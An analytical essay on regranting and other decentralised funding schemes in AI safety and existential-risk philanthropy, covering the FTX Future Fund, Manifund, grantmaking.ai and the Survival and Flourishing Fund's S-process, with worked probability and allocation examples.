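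One mid-sized grant worked as the staff had hoped. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity policy. Leach had an offer from a law firm and had to answer soon. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and Leach took the biosecurity post.

Regrantors put only about $1 million into biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, compared with $12 million from the open call. Regrantors gave $11 million to AI projects and $7 million to effective altruism itself. They presumably fund what they know, so whoever chooses them also influences how much money goes to work on each risk.

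### What the staff concluded

The staff liked regranting best of their funding methods. They thought most of the grants went to projects they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and that were about as good as those they funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call.

The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff rejected most of the rest quickly but spent a lot of time arguing over borderline cases. They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field but mostly heard from people already in it. A commenter on the update wrote that three weeks is too short for an outsider with a full-time job to work out a fundable idea, which seems right. The disappointing result may therefore be due more to the deadline than to the open-call format.

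Beckstead and colleagues also don't say whether their comparison of staff time includes the hours of regrantors, who take on much of the work under regranting. When one reader asked about this, another pointed out that an open call takes more of applicants' time, so a fair comparison would need to count both regrantors' and applicants' hours.

According to the update, the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. Only about $6 million therefore depended on trusting a regrantor's judgement over their own. Regranting helped mainly by finding projects, and much less by funding projects the staff would have turned down. A programme like that would offer rather little to critics who want to change whose values decide what gets funded.

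The fund was judging its own grants, only a few months after making them. Parker Whitfill, another commenter, suggested two more rigorous tests. Since the fund had partly randomised who took part, it could compare the grants of different kinds of regrantor, much as economists compare the rulings of randomly assigned judges. It could also approve some grants at random. Either test would require checking years later what had become of the projects, including the rejected ones.

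### The unilateralist's curse among 21 regrantors

Giving many people their own budgets risks the unilateralist's curse, in which one person can cause harm by doing something that others could have done but didn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

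In their model, N people each estimate a project's value, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. Everyone acts if their own estimate is above zero. If the project is actually harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth the more people there are.

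If each of the 21 regrantors independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one and funding it, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. With 100 regrantors, it is over 99%.

The same formula can also be used to argue for regranting. Suppose each regrantor has only a 20% chance of recognising that an unusual project is good. A single grantmaker would miss it 80% of the time, but the chance that all 21 regrantors miss it is 0.8²¹, or just under 1%, so it finds a backer 99% of the time.

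Requiring a second regrantor to agree prevents funding when exactly one regrantor likes the project. For the harmful project, the probability that exactly one likes it is 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰, or 38%, which leaves a 28% chance that at least two do.

| Who must approve | Harmful project funded | Good but unusual project funded |
|---|---|---|
| A single grantmaker | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of 21 | 66% | 99% |
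| Any two of 21 | 28% | 94% |
| Any three of 21 | 8% | 82% |
| A majority of 21 | almost never | 0.1% |

The second approval looks worthwhile here, because it prevents more than half of the harmful grants and loses only about one in twenty of the good ones. If the harm and the benefit are equally large, it is worth requiring unless such good projects outnumber harmful ones by more than about eight to one. With existential risks, the harm may be far larger than the benefit, which favours requiring three or more approvals.

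A majority vote does very well in Bostrom and colleagues' model, where the typical person's estimate is about right. It fails in the table because most regrantors misjudge the good project. Someone who believes that the best projects look odd to most experts should therefore prefer requiring two or three approvals over requiring a majority.

These figures assume that all 21 people consider the project. If only five do, and any one of them can fund it, the harmful project gets money 23% of the time and the good one 67%. The Future Fund didn't publish its list of regrantors, and commenters on the June update thought a public list would let applicants go from one regrantor to the next until somebody agreed. Regrantors would also face flattery from people who wanted money. But because the list was secret, applicants needed to know the right people, and the fund had no plans for another open call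 soon, so outsiders had few ways to get funding.

### Deliberation, caution and a central veto

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. People can share their information before anyone acts, though that takes time and they may still disagree. They can discount their own judgement. Or they can hand the decision to the group or one of its members. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, as a donor lottery's draw does.

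The second remedy requires a regrantor to reason, somewhat oddly, that their choice matters only if nobody else would fund the project, and that in that case everyone else has presumably judged it to be bad. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what fully rational people would do. Suppose 15 people must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, it is equally likely to be good or harmful, the two mistakes are equally bad, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. People with a favourable impression should then publish only about 15% of the time. If the paper is harmful, somebody will still publish it 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their own impression. If they talked to each other and took a majority vote, the figure would fall below 2%.

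The Future Fund relied mostly on its central veto. If the staff caught four in five harmful projects and wrongly blocked one good project in ten, the chance of funding a harmful project in the example would fall from 66% to 13%, and the chance of funding a good one from 99% to 89%. That prevents more harm than requiring a second approval, but loses a few more good projects. Giving more people a veto would block more good projects, which Bostrom and colleagues count as part of the curse. If five reviewers could each block a grant, and each wrongly blocked a good one 10% of the time, a good grant would be blocked 41% of the time.

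Beckstead and colleagues reported that few recommendations looked harmful, and admitted they may have blocked some worthwhile ones when they were unsure about the downsides. They usually answered within 72 hours, which is a short time to judge whether a biology project, for example, could help someone build a weapon. In the abstract of *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) describes as reasonable the worries about spending too fast and with too little oversight.

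The veto also didn't apply to grants led by the staff who held it. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $15 million to Longview, which listed both Beckstead and his colleague William MacAskill as advisers. This staff-led grant was about half the total that regrantors had given by June.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All of these calculations assume that people err independently, which is unlikely when one small team picks the regrantors, partly from its own network. If all 21 always agreed, they would act as a single grantmaker, with a 5% chance of funding the harmful project and a 20% chance of funding the good one. Shared opinions therefore weaken the curse and the case for having many regrantors equally.

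Shared beliefs also limit how much extra approvals can help. Suppose half of each regrantor's 5% chance of error comes from a belief that everyone in the group holds. The chance that at least one of them funds the harmful project is then 43%, compared with 66% if their errors were independent. Requiring a second approval cuts it to 12%. No number of further approvals can bring it below 2.5%, because all 21 regrantors are wrong together in those cases. A reviewer from outside the network could catch some of these shared errors.

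History gives some reason to worry less about lone action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, despite opposition from most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction risks, since no one would survive to record an extinction.

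### One fortune behind a hundred budgets

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and by the end of that day the fund's whole team had resigned. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The regranting trial had been due to end weeks before the bankruptcy, and the staff had planned to review the grants systematically then. They don't seem to have published a review, so it is unclear whether the regrantors' choices turned out better than the staff's.

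A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg, for *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. Korbinian Kettnaker, one of the people affected, had started a PhD at Cambridge in October on the promise of $158,000. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that none of the money had arrived by November. Kettnaker couldn't find other funding and left on 1 February.

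Grantees who had been paid feared that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back to repay FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023). According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the risk ended for most other grantees in the United States in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed.

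Regranting spread some of the decisions among more than 100 people with budgets, but nearly all the money still came from Bankman-Fried and three colleagues at FTX. Every budget therefore disappeared on the same day, and careful grantmaking could not have prevented that.

The economist Tyler Cowen was harsher in *A simple point about existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2022). He doubted that people connected with the fund could predict threats to humanity, since hardly any of them had foreseen the threat to the fund itself. That goes a bit far, because professional investors with far more resources also missed the fraud. But a few outsiders did hold back, including Our World in Data, which turned down $7.5 million after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE, which declined $485,000. Neither would tell Bloomberg why.

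FTX's collapse also hurt projects that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new commitments in this area and would have to raise its standards, because many more projects would now need its support. It invited applications from FTX grantees affected by the collapse and gave $753,162 to help some of them change careers.

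Several donors would have made the programme sturdier. If ten donors had each supplied a tenth of the budgets, and each had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would have been 40%, but each loss would have cost only a tenth of the money. This works only if the donors don't fail together. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because technology shares fell.

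## Manifund's regranting programme, 2023 to 2026

Manifund began regranting about six months after the FTX Future Fund collapsed. An anonymous donor, known only as D, had liked the Future Fund's regranting programme and wanted to put about $1.5 million into a new one. Manifund already had a website and a charity that could pay out grants. It has run the programme every year since, with much less money than the Future Fund had. Its oldest grants are now more than three years old.

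### How a grant is made

A regrantor can offer money to someone who hasn't asked for it, or choose a proposal from Manifund's website, where anyone may post one. The regrantor then explains the grant publicly, and Manifund checks the grant and pays it. According to Manifund (2025), the money can reach the grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant.

The names, amounts and reasons are public. Applicants can see who has a budget, which they couldn't at the Future Fund, and a new organisation can show the write-up to other funders. At the launch, Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. It described its own check as making sure that a grant was legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. That description doesn't mention downside risk, the main thing the Future Fund's staff looked for. Because one regrantor can act alone, the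 unilateralist's curse applies here too, and fast payment gives critics little time to object.

In 2023, D chose five well-known people, who could each give up to about $400,000. Manifund chose 11 others, with about $50,000 each, and deliberately included some with little or no record as grantmakers. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, and its engineer, Rachel Weinberg, who is married to Chen, also had $50,000 budgets. A commenter on the launch announcement thought this looked corrupt. Chen replied that they needed to make grants themselves to build a good product, and invited critics to judge the grants.

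For 2025, Manifund looked for regrantors with good taste in projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders cover poorly. It mostly avoided people who already had easy access to grant money. If the 13 regrantors who gave away $2 million that year each worked five hours a month, they spent 780 hours in total, or one hour for every $2,600. Coefficient Giving has one full-time employee for every $13 million it gives away a year, or roughly one hour for every $7,000. Regranting therefore probably takes more work per dollar than Coefficient's grantmaking. Regranting still costs little because regrantors are volunteers and Manifund asks large donors to add only 5% for its own costs.

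### Where $5 million went

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a running record of the programme, listed 331 grants worth $5.1 million in mid-2026, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,000, a twelfth of the Future Fund's average regrant. Manifund has since put the total budget to date at $5.2 million. Its whole platform distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, but this includes money from other donors and funds.

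In the latest complete cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants totalling about $2 million. Three-quarters of the grants were for $10,000 or less and paid for things like conference travel, short research projects and a musical about AI safety. The ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43% of the money. Forethought, a group that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most: $365,000 from five regrantors.

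Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, together directed about 40% of the cycle's money, while three of the first ten regrantors announced made no recorded grants. In 2023, D's regrantors were so busy that much of their money looked likely to go unspent, but three of them rushed to use it in the last weeks of the year. They then recommended more than Manifund had left, so it turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved. In its review of that year, Manifund concluded that some of the money could have gone out earlier or to slightly better projects. At a midpoint review, D had judged the grants somewhat better than expected.

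### The 53-fold return

Manifund's main evidence of success is one grant from August 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Jesse Hoogland, a former mentee, for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Three other regrantors brought the total to about $143,000, and the project grew into an organisation called Timaeus. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

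Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the regrantors would have earned if they had bought shares in a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but the calculation credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so the return is

$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme had cost.

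This leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its existing owners end up with a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction is x, the 2023 donors' holding shrinks by a factor of 1 − x in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and their stake is worth

$7.6 million × (1 − x)³

The table shows the result, in millions of dollars, for different values of x and different shares of the credit.

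| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | No dilution | 10% sold each year | 20% sold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% (Manifund's figure) | 7.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 13.9 | 9.8 |

Given Manifund's own 20% share of the credit, the grant's value would no longer cover the cost of the whole programme if Timaeus sold more than about 12% of itself a year. By comparison, startups often sell around 20% in a funding round.

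A more basic problem is that the return measures later funding rather than impact. Investors pay more for a startup's shares when they expect bigger profits, but the $160 million is money Resolution will spend, so it is a cost of the work. If Resolution spent it all and made AI no safer, this measure would still give the early donors a 53-fold return.

The calculation also judges success by Coefficient Giving's opinion. Regranting is supposed to find projects that Coefficient misses, but a good project that Coefficient never comes to like may score very low on this measure. One grantee, the French policy group SaferAI, can't take Coefficient's money, so it would probably score badly however well it did.

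Manifund picked its winner in hindsight, but this matters less than it might seem because in venture capital one success can pay for many failures. Valuing the other 200 projects at zero is also a conservative assumption, unless some of them did harm. But one success is weak evidence that regrantors choose better than other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses a quite different process, gave Timaeus $455,000 in the same year, and by the same arithmetic SFF's stake would be worth $24 million.

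Timaeus might also have done as well without the regrant. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, but credited the regrantors with getting it started several months sooner. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that the early public support helped it win money from SFF and others. A head start of a few months can be valuable when AI is developing quickly, but it doesn't justify giving the regrant a share of the credit for everything Timaeus did afterwards.

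Nobody has compared the regrantors' projects with similar ones that they passed over. Manifund could do this, since people posted 150 proposals on its site in 2023 alone, many of which regrantors didn't fund. The comparison would be less reliable than one based on a lottery, but it would show how often projects that regrantors passed over went ahead with other funding.

### Other successes and some poor fits

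Manifund (2026) lists six successes, including Timaeus. Manifund asked an AI model to rank all its regrants in hindsight, and all six were in the top eight.

One of the smallest grants seems better evidence for regranting than the one to Timaeus. In 2023 Becker found that Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had research ideas ready but wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for modest help with them. Becker paid Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and carried out a commissioned welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Large funders seldom make grants that small, and Long hadn't asked for one.

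The grant to Apollo Research is much less persuasive. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own. Three regrantors gave it $335,000 in late 2023, more than twice what they gave Timaeus. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2 million, so it would very probably have survived without the regrantors. Manifund concedes that the earlier funding makes the grant less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return, based on an investment round of about $20 million in 2026.

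Manifund has published much less about failures. Richardson came closest by naming three grants as poor fits for regranting. They total $550,000, about 11% of the money regranted by mid-2026. Chen added that the grants weren't necessarily bad, and that the money might simply have gone through another funder.

Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought a donor who wanted to support that work could have given to the centre directly. Hendrycks disputed the criticism, partly because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave still supported it because it was one of very few policy groups to have gained any influence in the EU.

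In the third grant, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a new benchmark, a test of what AI systems can do. Richardson feared that such benchmarks help companies train more powerful models and so make a catastrophe more likely. People in the field disagree about this, and outsiders couldn't judge the risk because the details were confidential. One regrantor chose the grant and Manifund let it through, which suggests that Manifund's check is weak protection against harmful projects.

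Richardson would have been happier if several regrantors had shared the cost, as they did with Timaeus, because that shows several experts approve. But Manifund reports that two of Timaeus's backers added money because Hubinger had endorsed it, so their approval was hardly independent. Public endorsements can also fail to bring in money. Chen remembers a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from.

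### Becker's experience

In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker describes giving away about $51,000 in 2023. Becker had expected a large professional network to supply ideas, but only one of the eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations. Becker had few in-person conversations that year, and suspected that people don't suggest founding a major organisation to someone who has only $50,000 to give.

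One advantage of the programme was that Becker prompted three of the eight grantees to ask for money at all. It also funded two others that were hard for philanthropists to support: a campaigner for a moratorium on frontier AI, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that then ran on $35,000 a year and now has five full-time staff. Having to defend each choice to professional peers also made Becker think harder about these grants than about ordinary donations.

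Becker worried that regranting might not scale well, because regrantors hear about only so many projects, so their first grants look unusually strong and later ones are likely to be weaker. Manifund uses a similar argument to support the programme, saying that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. If both are right, adding regrantors is better than enlarging budgets. With $5 million for 2026, Manifund would do both, initially giving 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each.

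### AI-company staff as regrantors and donors

D supplied nearly four-fifths of the regranting budgets in 2023. Manifund paid for the rest mainly from an SFF grant, so that money came from Jaan Tallinn. The funders of later rounds are harder to identify. Manifund's announcement for 2025 gives a total of $2.25 million but names no donors. Open Philanthropy turned down Manifund's request for funding in 2023, so the programme at least began without money from the field's largest funder.

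The regrantors are less independent of the AI industry. At least two of D's five, Hubinger and Tristan Hume, worked at Anthropic. Hume directed $150,000 to MATS, a training programme whose graduates often join safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Manifund said that both seemed willing to pay for the talent MATS brings to "their company and field". In the 2025 cycle, Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic directed about 28% of the money. Becker has since joined Anthropic.

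For 2026, Manifund (2026) named about 35 people it would like as regrantors, though not all had agreed. Six of them work at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Such people know the technical research well and meet promising researchers early. They seem willing to fund outside scrutiny, since Hume and Hubinger both backed Apollo, which has tested Anthropic's models before release. But an Anthropic employee would be in an awkward position if asked to fund a campaign to halt the company's work. The Astralis Foundation avoids this conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

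Manifund now wants AI-company staff to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. Separately, anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can join as a self-funded regrantor. Manifund handles the contracts and payments, and can arrange grants to individuals, loans, and investments in companies, which many charitable accounts don't allow. In a pilot, Leo Gao made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical AI safety.

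Self-funded regrantors give away their own money, so their grants are private donations with administrative help and a public explanation. This arrangement could bring in many new donors, but unlike the small budgets of 2023, it gives people without money no power over grants.

The newsletter *Funding Anthropalypse* estimates that more than $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI could be available to charities in 2027, about 20 times the AI safety giving that Manifund's funder list projects for 2026. The estimate comes from advice to charities on how to win a share, and much of the money may go to other causes or arrive later. If just 1% went through regranting, that would be $370 million, enough for 7,400 budgets of $50,000, and Manifund has the equivalent of only about two full-time staff.

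Many of these budgets would also depend on Anthropic's share price, so a sharp fall could shrink hundreds of them at once.

### The grantmaking.ai round

A separate project, grantmaking.ai, tried an open call for small grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that AI safety is about to receive billions but has too few grantmakers to spend the money well, especially on small projects. Its solution is a public database where projects can ask for funding and donors can read other people's assessments. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for a first round in 2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and Manifund handled the payments.

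The round drew 581 applications. Screening removed 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received money, an average of $30,303 each. The success rate was 5.7%, close to the 4% rate in the Future Fund's open call. If all the funded projects came from the endorsed group, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million.

This is one of the few cases in the field where a funding lottery might have worked well, because there were many more endorsed projects than grants. However, 91 projects would have been too few to detect anything but a large effect.

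An open call helps people who don't know a regrantor, but this one did less to change who makes the funding decisions. Manifund noted when the round opened that its three initial reviewers, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were all Manifund regrantors.

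## The S-process: several evaluators, one or more funders

In the S-process, several evaluators study the same pool of applications without knowing how much money they will control, and the funder decides near the end how much to trust each one. A Manifund regrantor, by contrast, gets a fixed budget and decides alone how to spend it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, has used the S-process since 2019. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the rounds and develops the software.

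The S stands for simulation. The funder and the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, can use the software to try out many ways of dividing the money before settling on one (SFF, 2025).

### From curves to grants

Recommenders draw a marginal utility function for each application they evaluate. This curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given what the project already has. Most of the curves slope downwards, because a project's first $100,000 might pay its founder, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for work that could wait. Recommenders also write notes, discuss the applications and redraw their curves when they change their minds. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct the next dollar. The software then calculates the grants, and the funder can make final adjustments.

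Suppose one recommender has $100,000 to divide between projects X and Y. X's next dollar is worth 10 when X has no money, and this value falls evenly to 0 at $200,000. Y's next dollar starts at 6 and falls to 0 at $120,000. If x and y are the amounts they have received, in thousands of dollars, then

value of X's next dollar = 10 − 0.05x

value of Y's next dollar = 6 − 0.05y

The software gives each dollar to the project where it is worth more. X therefore gets the first $80,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. The next dollar is now worth the same to both projects, so they share the remaining $20,000 equally. X ends up with $90,000 and Y with $10,000, and another dollar would be worth 5.5 to either.

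The same curves work for any budget, so recommenders can draw them before anyone knows how much money there will be. With $200,000, for example, X would get $140,000 and Y $60,000. The curves also show how to allocate money beyond the funder's budget. After its 2025 round, SFF published recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding, for other donors to use.

When there are several recommenders, they take turns giving to whatever they value most at that point, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an SFF recommender four times. Suppose a second recommender, also with $100,000, agrees about X but thinks Y is worthless, and so puts everything into X. The first now gives X only $40,000 and Y $60,000, so X again ends up with $140,000.

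The first recommender's opinion of X hasn't changed, but their contribution has dropped from $90,000 to $40,000 because someone else is paying. A small contribution can therefore mean either that the recommender thought little of the project or that others had already covered most of what it needed.

The procedure also doesn't require a majority, so a project can get a large grant if one recommender loves it and the funder trusts that recommender. This helps unusual projects, which a committee might reject, but it leaves less protection against a recommender's bad idea.

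### Quick grants, tracks and an average recommender

A round takes months, so SFF gives "speculation grantors" budgets to make quick grants while it is under way. These grants are advances on the amounts the recommenders later settle on. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences, had been awarded $80,000 of its $1.5 million before the 2025 round ended. If the recommenders settle on less than the advance, SFF doesn't reduce the grant. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, had an advance of $520,000 when the recommenders settled on $383,000. These excesses totaled $590,000 in 2025, about 8% of the money awarded in advance.

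Speculation grantors also decide much of what the recommenders see, because only applications with a speculation grant are sure to be considered. In a discussion under Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced a newer platform, someone involved in running SFF's process noted that recommenders can bring in other applications if they evaluate them. An applicant without a speculation grant still needs to catch a busy recommender's attention.

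In 2024, SFF added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track alongside its Main Track. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes freedom and fairness as values crucial for humanity's survival and flourishing in the era of AI. Each track has its own recommenders, who can recommend money for any eligible application, even one unrelated to their track's theme.

The software also creates a Synthetic Mean Recommender, an imaginary evaluator whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves, adjusted so that each recommender has equal influence. Suppose three recommenders each have a favourite project, which they value at 10 and the other two value at 0, while all three value a fourth project at 6. Each would fund their own favourite first, but each favourite averages only 3.3, so the Synthetic Mean Recommender would fund the fourth project first. This method therefore gives some money to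 projects that many recommenders like but few would put first.

### Disagreements in the 2025 round

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well over the $10–20 million that SFF had expected. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Who recommended it | People | SFF's estimate | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 2.5 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 4.7 |
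| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 0.6 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | no figure | 3.58 | none |

The three Freedom Track recommenders directed 41% of the money, more than three times the top of SFF's estimate for their track. They were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and an anonymous recommender. The track had also exceeded its estimate a year earlier, but only slightly, with $3.29 million against an expected $1–3 million, according to SFF (2024).

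The Freedom Track's name is a poor guide to what its recommenders funded. Applications that targeted freedom received $11.82 million from all the recommenders together, so at least $2.2 million of the track's recommendations must have gone to other applications. Tallinn's confidence in particular people seems to have mattered much more than SFF's planned spending on freedom. SFF said that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks meant less.

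The next table shows how differently the groups spread their money. The amounts are in thousands of dollars, and some don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
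| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |

MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, got 34 times as much from the Freedom Track as from the Main Track. SecureDNA got 18 times as much from the Main Track as from the Freedom Track. Of the 88 grants SFF listed, 30 came entirely from a single track. A committee that had to agree on every grant would probably have turned some of these down.

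The MIRI figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, were two of the six Main Track recommenders, and they presumably stayed out of decisions about MIRI. The Main Track may also have given less because the Freedom Track was already funding MIRI. SecureDNA is a better example of the disagreement, although the second explanation could apply there too.

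FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received almost three-quarters of its money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. None of the three tracks gave it more than $170,000, but several recommenders must have thought it fairly good. Both of the larger tracks supported Palisade, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Much of MIRI's money also depended on other donors, because its recommendation included a matching pledge of $1.392 million. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025. The funder promises to match outside donations up to a limit. At a matching rate of 1, an organisation has to raise $100,000 to claim a $100,000 pledge, and at a rate of 3 it has to raise about $33,000. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the round, or 28%. SFF hoped they would make organisations less dependent on it, and the algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them because each grant would bring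 in outside money.

The S-process takes little of evaluators' time for the amount of money it distributes. SFF asks each recommender for about 30 hours, so twelve people would have spent 360 hours, or one hour for every $95,000. Even if they spent three times as long, that would be one hour for every $32,000, compared with roughly $7,000 at Coefficient Giving. These figures leave out the time of speculation grantors, SFC's staff and applicants, but they still suggest that SFF does very little study per dollar granted.

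### A larger and more strained round

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. The round totaled $63.13 million, over 80% more than in 2025, and the Freedom Track again far exceeded its estimate. Each funder can decide separately how much to trust each recommender. SFF gained a second source of money, but the field gained no new one, because Moskovitz was already one of its main donors.

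SFF has tended to give more than it estimated. Its list of past rounds shows that every round from the second half of 2022 to 2024 exceeded the top of its estimate, and the 2025 round did so by almost $15 million. Applicants could hardly plan around the budget, because it wasn't fixed until the end.

One of the six Main Track recommenders in 2026 published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders had made their decisions. The recommender liked the basic idea, which lets people with different views each fund what they think best and leaves the funder in control, but thought it was executed so badly that a better system with the same budget could do substantially more good. The recommender guessed that SFF still achieved more than half of what such a system would.

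The critique began with the workload. SFF gave recommenders one hour to glance at 150–200 applications and rate their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that the critic thought they hadn't read a single one in full, and many recommenders relied on AI summaries. The software had bugs and sometimes deleted changes. Recommenders often knew little about an organisation's history, how long its money would last or whether another funder would step in. Nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

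A more serious problem for the method was that some curves didn't match what recommenders believed. One recommender's curves showed the value of extra money falling to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant. After the critic objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Someone in the same round, who thought they might be that recommender, later said the limit had made more sense in context but endorsed the critique as a whole.

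A badly drawn curve can shift a lot of money without looking wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the recommender mistakenly has the value of an extra dollar to X reach zero at $100,000 instead of $200,000. X would then get $60,000 and Y $40,000, with the next dollar worth 4 at either project. X would lose $30,000, even though the recommender still ranked it first and valued its first dollar correctly. A recommender who named a grant size for each project would be less likely to make this mistake, but those sizes would be of little use once the budget changed.

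Applicants waited five months from the deadline for a decision, and the main round ran only once a year. The critic found the application exceptionally long, although a commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health found it easy by comparison.

SFC's reply corrected several details. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50, and they could use the software to divide up the deeper work. People, not an AI model, had written the confusing short names of the proposals. In its records of the critic's edits, SFC found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text, and offered to restore them. It added that speculation grantors had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so not everyone had to wait for the round to end. It argued that a shorter form would bring in more careless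 applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention.

These corrections matter, but they don't address the complaint about time. Thirty hours over 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, before subtracting time for meetings, skimming or discussion. Mowshowitz still thinks well of SFF overall but found the specific criticisms valid, and has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more. According to Mowshowitz, the tools, applicants and budget had all improved, but nobody could keep more than 200 applications in mind at once and the process was "clearly breaking down".

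### The argument over advocacy and the advisory panel

Recommenders and organisers also disagreed about which projects SFF should consider. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, SFF tried confusing eligibility rules, some meant to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money. The critic thought the rules wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and could make SFF miss some good grants. The second recommender, who endorsed the critique, had a larger concern but agreed to SFF's suggestion to hold off writing about it until SFF settled its policy in September. It is unclear what that concern was.

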